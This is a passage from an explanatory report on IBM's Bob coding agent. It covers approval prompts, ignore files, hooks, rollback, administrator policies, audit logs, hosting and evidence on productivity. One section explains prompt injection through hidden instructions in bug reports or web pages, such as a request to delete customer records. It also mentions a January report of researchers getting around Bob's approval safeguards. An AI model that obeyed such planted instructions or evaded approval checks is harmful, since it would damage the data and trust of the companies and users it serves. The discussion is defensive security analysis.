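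When an optional setting called Command Security Verification is on, Bob checks commands for signs that they might leak passwords, delete a lot of data or request administrator rights. If it finds any, it asks for approval, even if the command is on the allowed list.

Even with auto-approval turned on for the MCP group, the developer also has to approve each tool separately, for one task or permanently. This is sensible because a bug tracker may offer one tool that reads tickets and another that deletes them.

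A developer in a hurry can easily widen Bob's permissions. When Bob requests approval for a command, the developer can approve it once, edit it first, or choose "Approve for task". The last option adds the command to the task's allowed list and turns on auto-approval for commands on that list until the task ends.

At the April launch, IBM advised most developers to auto-approve reading, approve changes by hand for at least the first few weeks, and be especially careful with commands and outside systems. IBM's documentation also warns against ever using auto-approval in production, meaning the systems a business and its customers use.

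### How closely developers check

An approval prompt only helps if the developer reads it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September and found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Bob uses MCP for much of that last category.

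Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of those who reviewed less. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and see more prompts.

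The survey relied on self-reported habits, and its respondents came mainly through LinkedIn and a paid online panel, so they don't represent all developers. The researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. Most respondents used Claude Code or GitHub Copilot, but Bob's prompts require the same kind of attention.

Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to personal data and two other risky kinds of action. They may simply be more careful people, but a diff also gives them something specific to check. In August, IBM added a setting that opens Bob's proposed edits in the editor before applying them, so the developer can correct a line before approving. Commands have no such preview, so the developer has to work out a command's effects from its text.

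Approval prompts are also a poor way to catch misunderstandings. In the survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command. If Bob has misread "timeout", its edit to the session file will still look safe, so the developer has to check whether it is the right edit.

Version 2's default seems a reasonable compromise. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, so removing the prompts for reading may help developers concentrate on the rest. Developers who also auto-approve edits and commands give up that scrutiny. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, developers often wanted firm limits, a view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo its actions, and Bob has some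 controls of each kind.

### Ignore files and rules

A developer can hide files from Bob by listing them in a file called `.bobignore`. The list might include password files, encryption keys or a whole folder of customer data. Developers can also make exceptions, for instance to hide every document in a project except the introduction.

According to IBM's *Security guidelines*, the list covers only the current project, some write operations might bypass it, and it doesn't create a sandbox, which would seal Bob off from the rest of the computer. The list controls the tools Bob uses to open files, so a program Bob starts, such as a test suite, may still be able to read a hidden file. IBM therefore advises customers never to give Bob passwords directly. It recommends keeping them in separate files or a password manager, and giving AI systems access that expires.

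Custom rules are weaker. A team might write "never edit the payment code without a test" in its rules file. IBM says such rules enforce standards on Bob just as they do on developers, but Bob can ignore a rule, as developers sometimes do. Rules are good for conventions such as file naming, but a team shouldn't rely on one to protect its payment system.

A team can enforce a rule with a hook, which runs the team's own check before each tool call and can block the call. For example, a hook could reject any edit to the folder that holds the payment code. An ordinary program makes this decision, so the model can't override it. If the hook crashes, though, Bob carries on unless the team has configured the hook to block.

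### What rollback can undo

If Bob makes a bad edit, the developer can restore the earlier files. In version 1, this worked only in projects that used Git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. Version 2 saves its own copies of files before changing them, and the developer can restore files to how they were before a whole task, one turn of the conversation or a single tool call.

IBM's *Rollback* lists several gaps. Bob doesn't save changes the developer makes by hand, and restoring files overwrites any unsaved work. Deleting an old task also deletes its saved copies. Rollback skips databases, logs, files the team has told Git to ignore, and `.env` files, which hold a program's settings and often its passwords. Rollback can't repair any of these if Bob damages them, which is another reason to list them in `.bobignore`.

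More importantly, rollback only restores files. Suppose Bob runs a command to delete expired sessions from the company's database, and it deletes active ones too. The developer can restore the code in seconds, but the active sessions are still gone and their users have to log in again. Rollback also can't unsend an email, reopen a ticket Bob closed through MCP, or recall code Bob pushed to a shared server. Commands and MCP calls therefore deserve the closest look before approval, yet connected tools were in the category that developers in the survey most often allowed without review.

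### Hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or a bug report, hoping the model will follow them. Approval is an important defense because even a model that follows the hidden instructions needs permission to run a command.

Verdict lists further defenses that IBM has built into Bob: prompt normalization, scanning for sensitive data, real-time policy enforcement and AI red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Normalization usually means converting text to a standard form, which can expose characters a human reader wouldn't see. Scanning can catch a password before it leaves the company, and policy enforcement can block actions the company forbids. But an attacker can also write in plain English. A bug report that asks Bob to delete old customer records looks much like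 a real request, so a filter may not catch it.

In January 2026, researchers reported that they could get around the approval safeguards in Bob's test version. When Bob went on general sale three months later, IBM claimed to have built security controls "into every step". IBM has since rebuilt the agent, and its page on permissions now describes the optional check for risky commands. That page doesn't mention the January report, so a customer can't tell from it whether IBM fixed the weakness. A company's security team should ask IBM, and test Bob's approvals before giving it access to anything important.

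### Controls for administrators

Since 31 August, administrators have been able to lock some of Bob's settings on developers' computers. They can use the same systems that already manage the company's Windows, Mac and Linux machines. IBM's *Group policies* describes four policies:

- Administrators can turn off auto-approval for any group of actions, such as edits or commands, and developers can't turn it back on.
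- They can delay or stop automatic updates, which gives the company time to test a new version but may also delay security fixes.
- They can fix the address through which Bob reaches its servers.
- They can impose hooks, which run before the developer's own and which the developer can't remove.

None of these policies sets the list of allowed commands, although a hook could do a similar job. Turning off auto-approval guarantees only that developers will see the prompts. If that means dozens of prompts a day, developers may well approve more of them without reading them.

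The policies apply only to Bob IDE, so they don't bind a developer who uses Bob Shell. On Linux, if the policy file is missing or has a formatting error, such as a misplaced comma, Bob starts without enforcing any policies. On any system, Bob silently ignores an imposed hook if its configuration isn't valid. It would be safer for Bob to refuse to start, or at least to show a warning. Because locked settings appear as read-only in Bob, administrators can check that a policy is working by looking at the settings on a few machines.

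### Records of what Bob did

IBM's *Requesting SIEM integration* says that Enterprise customers who want Bob's audit events in their own security software can't set up the connection themselves and have to open a support case. The work usually takes a few days. IBM has tested the connection with Splunk, a widely used monitoring product, and can connect other products on request.

Verdict reports that Bob documents its actions in real time through Bob Shell. This record is especially useful when a script runs Bob overnight with nobody watching. The team has to decide in advance what such a run may do, and can then use the record to judge whether those limits were sensible.

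Only 20% of the developers in the survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so a company-wide record could capture actions that would otherwise go unrecorded. The record can't prevent a first mistake, but an alert might help staff prevent another. For example, security staff could ask for an alert whenever Bob runs a command on a production server.

### The DevSecOps package

IBM's security add-on, the DevSecOps package, scans the code for security flaws, whereas the other controls limit what Bob does while writing it. IBM claims on Bob's product page, *AI coding agent*, that catching vulnerabilities earlier leads to fewer problems later and makes audits easier. This is plausible, because a developer can fix a flaw more easily before release than after an attack, but the page has no figures for how many flaws Bob catches.

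Scanners are generally good at finding known patterns, such as a password written into the code, but they are less likely to detect that a program does the wrong thing. If Bob adds a login timeout to the website but not to the mobile app, the code might still pass the scan, even though a stolen phone could stay logged in for months.

### Where Bob runs

IBM added regions in Japan and Europe to its hosted service for customers that have to keep data in a particular place. Choosing a region may not be enough to meet that requirement, because IBM distinguishes between where a model handles a prompt, where other processing happens, and where the data is stored. A customer with strict rules should check all three.

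Companies can also host Bob themselves. IBM supports this on Red Hat OpenShift, its subsidiary's platform for running software in a company's own data center or cloud. IBM says Bob can also run in sovereign clouds, which keep data under a particular country's control, and on air-gapped networks, which aren't connected to the internet.

A company that hosts Bob can still use a model hosted elsewhere. Mishra and Sundaresan give the example of a bank that runs a model on its own machines for its core banking software and uses an outside model for less sensitive work. The table compares these two arrangements with IBM's hosted service.

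| Setup | Where the model runs | Supported models include | Who chooses the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's cloud | On IBM's or a supplier's servers | Claude, Mistral and Granite families | Bob's router |
| Self-hosted Bob, outside model | On a supplier's servers | Claude Sonnet 5.0, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Sol | The customer |
| Self-hosted Bob and model | On the customer's machines | NVIDIA Nemotron, Poolside Laguna | The customer |

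Only the last setup works on an air-gapped network, so customers with such networks can't use Claude, Gemini or GPT models on them. Even customers who connect to an outside service may have to wait for new models. By October, Vals AI's leaderboard included newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI than the four that Mishra and Sundaresan name.

Self-hosting customers also lose the model router. IBM plans to add one in a later release, but for now they have to find a suitable model, pay for it and decide when to use it. However, a company with only one approved model knows which model wrote its code, and some users of the hosted service have been asking for that information.

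Otherwise, self-hosted Bob has most of the usual features, including the editor, Bob Shell, skills, modes and parallel tool calls. Customers can add the Java, IBM i and IBM Z packages if their license allows it. LeMagIT's *IDE agentique* (2026) adds that customers must be prepared to manage the machines. A company that wants to run Nemotron or Laguna should try Bob with that model on its own code before buying much hardware, because people who use hosted Bob are using different models.

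Self-hosting lets a company control where its code goes, but Bob can still delete the wrong file on the company's own server. An air-gapped network does remove the serious danger of a deceived model sending the company's secrets out over the internet.

### Whether IBM trains models on customers' code

In its April launch post, IBM said that it doesn't use customers' prompts as training data. Kuruppath (2026), in *Help me answer security review*, asked on IBM's community forum how to prove this to a security team. Libby Lavrova, replying for the Bob team, quoted the more precise early-access terms, under which IBM would not use customers' content or Bob's outputs to train foundation models or embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare and search it. Customers could separately choose to send feedback, which IBM would use to improve the product.

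Lavrova said new terms would follow when Bob went on general sale, so customers should now rely on their current contract. They should also check how long IBM keeps their prompts and who can read them, because a promise about training doesn't cover either. A company that connects self-hosted Bob to an outside model also sends its code to the model's supplier, so it needs a similar promise from that supplier.

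## How do IBM staff and customers say they use Bob?

Ash Minhas, a technical content manager and AI advocate at IBM, uses Bob to build demonstrations and prototypes. He told Brodsky, who also works for IBM, that Bob has become part of his daily workflow. He has Bob scan the documentation and specifications instead of researching an idea at length before starting, and soon has a prototype to try.

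He says the first 30% of a project is "super easy", and the next 50% takes more back-and-forth prompting. For the last 20%, he has to read the code. He then either writes a more precise prompt, which may accidentally undo some of the finished work, or writes the code by hand.

Minhas's account is good evidence that this use is practical, especially since he explains where it gets difficult. It can't show how many of his colleagues work the same way or how much they gain. His job includes promoting AI, and a demonstration doesn't have to be as reliable as a payroll program. Most of the other named people who have described their work with Bob also have a tie to IBM or sell services related to its products.

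### Other IBM staff

Gabe Goodhart, IBM's chief architect of AI open innovation, described his routine in unusual detail in an interview on IBM's website. He uses both Bob Shell and Claude Code, and decides how closely to supervise them by the type of job:

- For a new project, he writes a description that includes licensing and testing requirements, and works out a plan with the agent. He then lets it write the code unsupervised. He commits the result unedited and revises it piece by piece.
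- For a bug or small feature, he has the agent write a script that reproduces the problem if he needs one, and checks that it really does. He tells the agent how to run the tests and watches its edits closely.
- For a large feature or difficult bug, he supplies his own thinking so far, with links to similar work, and stays closely involved throughout.

Goodhart never lets an agent commit code, because he wants to decide when work is done. Frequent commits would also help with Minhas's problem, since a developer can return to the last good version after a bad prompt. Goodhart finds he gets distracted more easily now that agents do the detailed work, because he often has three jobs going at once. Version 2's background tasks could make the distraction worse.

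John Duigenan, a senior engineer who also leads technology sales at IBM, had largely stopped programming as he rose through the company. He now uses Bob in what IBM describes as an experiment to test whether companies could replace some of their smaller software subscriptions with programs they own. Duigenan settles a system's purpose and main design decisions before Bob writes any code, and he spends more time reviewing code than writing it. He says teams have to plan for the maintenance and security work that a company takes on when it drops a subscription.

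In *Getting Real with IBM Bob*, Markus Eisele (2026) of IBM's developer strategy team says he uses Bob for work he tends to put off, such as moving old SQL code to the PostgreSQL database and writing scripts for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers. He has also used it to test MCP connections. A reply under his post, apparently his own, says he hadn't had access to a codebase large enough to make Bob struggle. A bank therefore can't infer much from his good results about how Bob would handle millions of lines of code.

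IBM has published less about how its product teams use Bob. According to IBM's April release, the developers of Maximo, its software for managing equipment, tested Bob on generating, restructuring and updating code. The team behind Instana, which monitors software, used it for "selected tasks" that IBM doesn't name. IBM reports large time savings for both teams.

### IBM as Bob's first customer

IBM calls itself Bob's first customer. It released version 2's features in stages to a large group of its staff from early May 2026, up to seven weeks before the public release on 24 June. IBM's developers work on everything from mainframes to cloud services, so they should run into a wide range of problems. By November, IBM counted 170,000 internal users, according to Mikhaleva.

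Testing on staff has limits, however. IBM's employees presumably don't pay for Bobcoins, and they can probably get help from the Bob team more easily than customers can. Despite internal use, IBM i developers still had to copy their code off the server when version 1 went on sale, and the first release of version 2 had a fault that overloaded new tasks with information about the repository.

It isn't clear how freely IBM's developers chose Bob. The Stack's *Big Blue says its sleeper AI tool 'Bob' boosted dev productivity 45%* (2026) reported in April that IBM had moved "its entire developer team" to the tool, which sounds like a company decision. Yet Goodhart also uses Claude Code, so at least one senior employee had a choice, though his undated interview may describe an earlier period. Sundaresan told Nicoud that staff had given a lot of positive feedback, and he mentioned no complaints.

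According to The Stack, Bob became available in late March, but IBM hadn't announced it, so only 200 people had signed up. The customers IBM quoted in its April release had therefore probably used a preview version.

### Asking Bob to redesign a system

One of the most detailed and critical accounts is *Modernize application architectures with IBM Bob*, by Feced Mas and Buchmei, on IBM's website for developers. They don't name their employer. They asked Bob to redesign an invented system, Dates and Beans, which assigns eight-digit customs codes to agricultural products. In the old design, people clean the records by hand and upload them. A message queue passes the records to worker programs, which call a language model for each one. Results take days, and the bills are high.

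Feced Mas and Buchmei first gave Bob a fairly short prompt in Ask mode. They liked its suggestions to stop the uploads, store known codes for reuse, and pay for computing only when the system was running. But Bob also removed the message queue, which holds requests until a worker is free. Without it, a sudden rush of requests could overload the system.

They then wrote a much longer prompt for Plan mode and got a better proposal. For example, it added a step that sorts requests by difficulty so that simple ones could skip the language model. But Bob removed the queue again, wrote so much that the design was hard to find, and didn't recommend specific technologies.

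The long prompt probably caused much of this. Its instructions were to prefer simpler services "over VMs and queues", name the role of each component, and cover nine separate items in a single response. Concrete examples were optional. The short prompt didn't discourage queues, though, so it doesn't explain why Bob removed the queue the first time.

Bob was more useful when they asked a narrower question. They had already chosen Conductor OSS to coordinate the system's steps, and asked Bob to compare it with alternatives. Bob recommended Temporal instead. They kept Conductor, partly because it could use PostgreSQL as a task queue and needed no extra infrastructure, but they found the comparison helpful. They concluded that Bob can speed up the search for options, but an engineer still has to choose.

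### Customers in IBM's publicity

In IBM's July press release, Kevin Sligar, chief technical architect at the banking software company Jack Henry, says Bob helps the company's engineers develop RPG code faster, improve its quality, and learn from "decades of accumulated system knowledge". The engineers had struggled to maintain a large RPG codebase as the company's range of applications grew. Sligar doesn't describe a particular program or explain how the engineers check Bob's work, so his statement shows only that a large IBM i customer uses Bob and is willing to praise it publicly.

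Medhost makes IBM i software for community and rural hospitals. Its programmers needed a lot of time to change old business logic, and few developers knew the older RPG syntax. According to IBM's case study, Medhost's programmers used Bob during the preview to explain complex programs and trace how data moved through them. Michael Bowen, Medhost's senior vice president of technology, called the test a success in a webinar with IBM's chief architect for IBM i. IT Jungle reports that Medhost tried Bob alongside other AI assistants and did not test it widely among its developers.

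Migrato, a Dutch company whose software sorts documents, used Bob to rebuild its product's installer in C++ and left the rest of the product in Java. The old installer needed Java to start, which made it harder to move the product off Java 8. IBM's *Breaking a Java 8 deadlock to open up the way forward* describes planning, implementation and validation stages. The developers used the old installer as a reference for how the new one should behave. This seems a good job for an agent, because an installer is fairly small and the developers can compare the two versions directly.

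The table lists other users from the April release, an IBM article about customers in Belgium and the Netherlands, and the testimonials on IBM's Bob website.

| User | Where IBM quotes them | What they use Bob for |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Aiken, Ernst & Young | April press release | Restructuring, testing and documenting a tax platform |
| Veran Pokornić, APIS IT | April press release | Documenting old mainframe code and migrating .NET services for government systems |
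| Hans Boef, Novadoc (an IBM partner) | Belgium and Netherlands article | Analyzing an old document system and building a tool to manage its settings |
| Jef Jansen, Integration Designers | Belgium and Netherlands article | Connecting clients' systems |
| Joe Donofrio, Wolff Bros | Bob website | Moving RPG programs to Java and checking rewritten logic |
| Jasmine Kaczmarek, M.R. Williams | Bob website | Interpreting and documenting old RPG code |
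| Shigeru Ueda, Chukyo TV | Bob website | Finding where students may get stuck in course materials |

Many of these people use Bob to understand or document old code. Their accounts are some evidence that Bob is useful for such work, but IBM chose the quotes and would be unlikely to include a customer whose project failed. Some of the praise also comes from brief use. Sumant Panda of Tech Mahindra, an IT services company, said he was "mightily impressed" after his team tested Bob in a workshop at IBM Belgium.

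Steve Cast of Fresche Solutions says in a testimonial that Bob won't invent an answer if someone asks about an RPG operation that doesn't exist. Bob may well have answered correctly when Cast tried this, but language models can make up plausible answers, and a few correct replies don't show that Bob never will.

### Consultants who work with Bob

Rael Rodning works for Evolving Solutions, which advises companies on using Bob, so she has a commercial reason to recommend it. She calls herself a "huge fan", but in TechChannel's *An IBM Bob Early Adopter Shares Tips and Tricks* she also described an expensive mistake. She opened a folder containing about 30 projects and let Bob read all of it. Over about four hours, she used the equivalent of 40 Bobcoins, a full month's allowance on the original Pro plan, mostly on projects unrelated to her request. She now tells Bob which folder to work in and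 which others it may consult.

Rodning usually starts with a written specification of the business requirements and technical limits. This uses fewer Bobcoins than a vague request and leaves a record of what she wanted. She also pastes in error messages for Bob to explain. When she has time, she writes the code herself and has Bob review it, so she doesn't lose the skill.

She especially recommends using Bob to document old programs while the people who wrote them are still available to correct the documentation. If an RPG programmer is leaving in a month, for example, the company could have Bob describe the code now and ask the programmer to check the description. The programmer might also remember the reason for a comment such as "do not change".

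Her main warning is not to use Bob for code that nobody on the team can check. She had recently bent this rule by having Bob write code for IBM i, a platform she doesn't know, for an internal demonstration. She planned to have a colleague who knows the platform review the code.

Ensono's *What a Video Game Taught Us About AI and Modernizing Core Systems*, a blog post from an IT services company, describes how employee Martin Donegan used Bob to turn a credit card system written in COBOL and assembler into a web application. The post calls the result a success, but the new application could work as a website and still calculate interest differently from the original system. The post also attributes the result to Bob's training on "decades of real mainframe and Power code". That is doubtful as a general explanation of Bob's abilities, because Bob relies partly on general-purpose models such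 as Claude.

### Independent users and critics

Nick Litten, an independent IBM i developer who sells programming courses, was enthusiastic from the start, writing in January that Bob "actually delivers something useful" for IBM i (Litten, 2026, *Adventures with PROJECT BOB*). IBM's *What is RPG modernization?* cites him as an expert, so he isn't entirely detached from the company, but he has also criticized Bob's price.

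In *What's New with IBM-i BOB v2.0?*, Litten (2026) called it "a little annoying" that IBM introduced the IBM i package for another $40 when he was already paying $200 a month for the Ultra plan. He suggested that serious IBM i developers may do better with the package and the cheaper Pro+ plan, which together cost $100 a month. He particularly liked the package's IBM i Developer Mode but was waiting to see whether it would save Bobcoins, as IBM claimed. He published the post two days after version 2 came out, and much of it summarizes the new features.

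Reactions were more mixed in TechFinitive's *IBM Bob is out… so what do users and experts think?*, published the week of the April launch. Ana Riabova, who works in marketing at the education company TripleTen, had built a handful of prototypes with Bob. As someone who isn't an engineer, she found it helpful that Plan mode made her define a task before the agent started. But for anything she expected to keep revising, she wanted to know which model Bob was using.

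Richard Demeny, founder of Canary Wharfian, found Bob "generally okay" but wouldn't use it daily because it tended to mix things up or leave them out. Elmer Morales, founder of koder.com, complained of a "clunky onboarding experience" and thought the name "Bobcoins" would put off companies' purchasing departments. Neither described a specific task, so their reviews are no easier to check than the praise in IBM's press releases. Both reviews predate version 2. Some others in the article, including the analyst Mark Vena, hadn't tried Bob at all.

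Gartner's review page for IBM Bob showed an average of 4.1 out of 5 from only eight ratings. The page lists reviewers by job and industry, not by name. One reviewer wrote in a critical comment, translated from Japanese, that "creating new programs is still difficult". Minhas had the opposite experience with the early stages of a prototype, though the reviewer may have been trying to finish a program for everyday use.

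## Does Bob make developers more productive?

Bob probably saves developers time on some kinds of work, but nobody outside IBM can tell how much. IBM's main figure comes from a survey in which employees who use Bob reported an average productivity gain of 45%. IBM does not appear to have published an experiment comparing developers who used Bob with those who did not. Such experiments on other coding agents have had mixed results.

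### IBM's survey figures

IBM gave three figures when Bob went on general sale in April 2026.

| Who | Claimed gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed Bob users across IBM | 45% higher productivity on average | Users' own reports |
| Surveyed developers on the Instana team | 70% less time on selected tasks, or 10 hours a week, on average | Developers' own reports |
| The Maximo developer team | 69% less time on some code generation and restructuring | An estimate after a test |

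IBM did not say how many people answered, how it chose them, what it asked, or what they were comparing Bob with. A developer who had never used AI and one switching from watsonx Code Assistant could both report a 45% gain, but they would be measuring it from different starting points.

It also isn't clear whether the 45% means more output or less time per job. If developers produce 45% more in the same time, each job takes about 31% less time (1 ÷ 1.45 = 0.69). If each job takes 45% less time, they can produce 82% more (1 ÷ 0.55 = 1.82). Unless the survey question specified which, some respondents may have meant more output and others less time.

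The figure is also older than the April release suggests. Sundaresan gave the same 45% average in the preview announcement, when Bob had just over 6,000 users at IBM, and SiliconANGLE's *IBM TechXchange 2025 was all about navigating the AI revolution* (2025) reported it that October as "over 45%". Nicoud repeated it when Bob had 10,000 users. By April there were 80,000, and in June IBM (2026) changed the wording to "more than 45%" in a South African press release. The average may have held steady while the number of users grew 13-fold, or IBM may have kept quoting an early result. In that case, the figure would describe only the first few thousand users, who were probably among the keenest.

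The Maximo figure has a similar problem. IBM says the tasks normally take days and took hours with Bob, but it doesn't say whether anyone did the same tasks without Bob. The word "normally" suggests that the team compared its results with past experience. A 69% saving would cut a two-day job to about five hours, but a five-day job would still take about a day and a half.

IBM also paid the research firm Omdia for a white paper, Azoff's *Enterprise-Scale Software Development in the AI-Native Era with IBM Bob* (2026). Azoff writes that tools like Bob offer "significant productivity gains" but includes no measurements of Bob.

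### What the Instana figures mean for a whole week

The Instana figures are the most useful of the three because IBM gives both a percentage and a number of hours. If a 70% saving equals 10 hours, the selected tasks used to take about 14.3 hours a week (10 ÷ 0.7) and now take 4.3. The other 25.7 hours of a 40-hour week stay the same, so the developer's total workload falls by 25%, to 30 hours. If the developer fills the free time with equally useful work, output rises by a third.

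This estimate is rough because it treats the survey averages as one typical developer. The time saved depends heavily on how much of the week goes to tasks that Bob can speed up. A developer who spends four hours a week on such tasks would save 2.8 hours, or 7% of the week. Even if Bob did the Instana tasks instantly, it would save at most 14.3 hours, or 36%, because it would not shorten the rest of the job.

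Saving a quarter of a week would still be excellent if the saving is real and the work doesn't reappear elsewhere. If a developer saves ten hours but colleagues spend three more reviewing the additional code, the company saves seven. Most people in GitLab's survey thought AI had moved the bottleneck to review. In October, *'Speeding up coding alone won't translate into business outcomes'* (Harris, 2026) reported similar results from an Atlassian survey, which found mixed gains and problems in the work around coding. Atlassian sells software for organizing that work, so it also has an interest in the finding.

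### Blue Pearl's three days

The most dramatic claim about Bob comes from Blue Pearl, a South African cloud consultancy. Its chief executive, Saireshan Govender, said in IBM's July press release that a modernization program planned to take 14 engineers nine months had taken three days. The plan amounts to 126 person-months. If all 14 engineers worked for those three days, they spent about two person-months and were roughly 60 times as productive as planned.

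The release doesn't name the program or explain what Blue Pearl delivered, how it tested the result, or how many people did the work. A nine-month plan might also include training, trials with users and a gradual launch, which would take longer than three days.

*The new pace of modernization*, an IBM case study from March 2026, describes a much smaller job at Blue Pearl, which upgraded BlueApp, its platform for matching consultants with work, from Java 11 to Java 25. IBM says the upgrade took about three days, compared with about 30 for similar past jobs, and saved more than 160 engineering hours. IBM gave the same figures in June, a month before the nine-month claim.

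At 160 hours per person-month, 126 person-months is about 20,000 hours, or more than 100 times the saving in the case study. The two claims may refer to different projects that both happened to take three days, or Govender may have been counting BlueApp as part of a larger program. Without an explanation for the difference, the larger claim is very weak evidence.

The smaller one is believable. On the first day, the team scanned the code and its dependencies and agreed on the conditions the new version had to meet. On the second, it changed the code, updated the libraries and got the builds and tests working. On the third, it ran more tests and security checks, compared the new version's speed with the old one's, and carried out a monitored release. IBM reports response times about 15% faster and no defects after deployment "during the initial stabilization window", but doesn't say how long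 that window was.

Coder Legion's *IBM Bob Turned a 30-Day Java Upgrade Into a 3-Day Sprint*, a promotional article on a site for developers, describes how Blue Pearl's team used Bob. The team first spent about three hours giving Bob architecture diagrams and other background. A senior developer then reviewed every recommendation before anyone acted on it. These steps make Blue Pearl's result more credible, but they also mean it came from experienced people working with Bob.

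The same article puts the application's regression test coverage at 92%, up from zero. If there were no automated tests before the upgrade, the team had to judge the new version partly with new tests, and some of its faults may have been written into those tests as expected behavior. The article also claims "100% functional equivalence" with the old system without explaining how anyone established it. It gives the target as Java 21 rather than 25, so its other details may also be unreliable.

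Coder Legion describes the usual 30 days as person-days, which would be 240 hours of work. Saving 160 hours would leave 80, or about three people working for three days. On those figures, Blue Pearl finished in 90% less time but saved about two-thirds of the labor. The labor saving could be larger, since IBM says "160+" hours, but a customer would still need to budget for hours of work as well as calendar days.

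Blue Pearl also has a reason to publicize the result, because it plans to sell similar upgrades. IBM says the project opened up 15–20 client opportunities. IBM's disclaimer says that the figures come from the client and that Blue Pearl used an early preview of Bob. Reframed's *Blue Pearl cut a 30-day Java upgrade to three days* sensibly treats the case as useful data, but not proof that other companies will save as much.

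### Other comparisons with a forecast

IBM's other customer stories also rely on forecasts. In IBM's *Unravelling the past, rebuilding the future, with Bob*, Veran Pokornić of APIS IT says that moving services took four to five hours and "would probably take a couple of weeks" without Bob. Migrato's new installer took three days, which IBM compares with a job "expected to take several weeks". In July, IBM (2026) announced that Bob had helped developers at Ejada Systems, a Saudi partner, cut the effort of analyzing old systems by "up to 40%", which is the best case rather than the average.

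Software projects often overrun, so the job might have taken even longer without Bob than the customer forecast. But IBM would probably not publicize a job that was expected to take two weeks and took three with Bob.

### METR's timed trials

An early 2025 trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found that developers' own impressions can be badly wrong. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

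In the trial, developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI, yet they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. IBM's 45% figure is also based on developers' own impressions. The trial doesn't show that Bob slows people down, though, because it tested tools that are now well out of date. The developers also knew their projects unusually well, while many of Bob's customers want help with code that hardly anybody remembers.

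METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these results in February. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
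| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results from the second trial suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both confidence intervals include zero, so they don't establish it. METR also considers the data unreliable because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

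METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than it measured. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble recording their time. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

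### Finishing faster but understanding less

An agent can save developers time now but slow them down later if they don't understand the code it wrote. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 54 computer science students, who had up to 50 minutes to build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half, chosen at random, got an agent that edited their code directly. The others got a chatbot that offered only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

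The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements, but they did much worse on 12 questions about what was in their own code and how it worked. All the students then had 20 minutes to add features with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did little better at extending it. After adjustment for the quality of the first version, they did worse.

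Among the agent's users, the seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who accepted changes just by typing their next request got 62%. The first group already knew more about web programming, which may explain part of the difference, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code scored 64%, so asking didn't obviously help, though they may have asked because they were already confused. These groups are too small to support firm conclusions.

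Professional programmers working on a familiar system might learn more from reviewing an agent's edits than students do. The experiment also used a deliberately limited chatbot, so it compares an agent with mostly manual coding. Still, IBM sells Bob partly to companies whose old programs only a few people understand. If their developers approve Bob's changes without learning how the new code works, these companies could end up with programs in a newer language that still only a few people understand.

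Students who used the agent knew they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. A survey of satisfied Bob users could therefore miss a loss of understanding.

### More code, but more complicated code

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) studied what happened to open-source projects after they began accepting code from agents. It compared each project's change in activity with the change over the same months in similar projects that had not adopted an agent. If activity in the similar projects rose by 10%, for example, only growth beyond 10% would count as an effect of the agent.

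The study separated 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools from 117 that had already used an editor with AI features. The table shows the average changes after adoption.

| Measure | No earlier AI tool | Earlier AI editor |
|---|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automated code checks | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
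| Complexity of the code | +35% | +43% |

In the first month, projects that were new to AI added about three times as many lines of code as expected. Their gains then shrank but lasted for the six months of the study. Projects that already had an AI editor gained little, and only briefly. Many of Bob's customers probably resemble the second group, because few companies in 2026 are trying AI coding tools for the first time. Customers moving from watsonx Code Assistant, for example, have already used one.

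Commits and lines of code measure activity rather than useful work, since an agent may write 200 lines where a person would write 50. The increase in complexity is more worrying for companies that keep their programs for decades, because complicated code takes longer to change safely. But agents may not have caused all of it. In projects that had already used an AI editor, complexity was rising unusually fast two months before an agent's first contribution. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens their comparison. The data also end in November 2025, before Bob went on sale.

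### Which way IBM's figures could be wrong

The weaknesses in IBM's evidence don't all point in the same direction.

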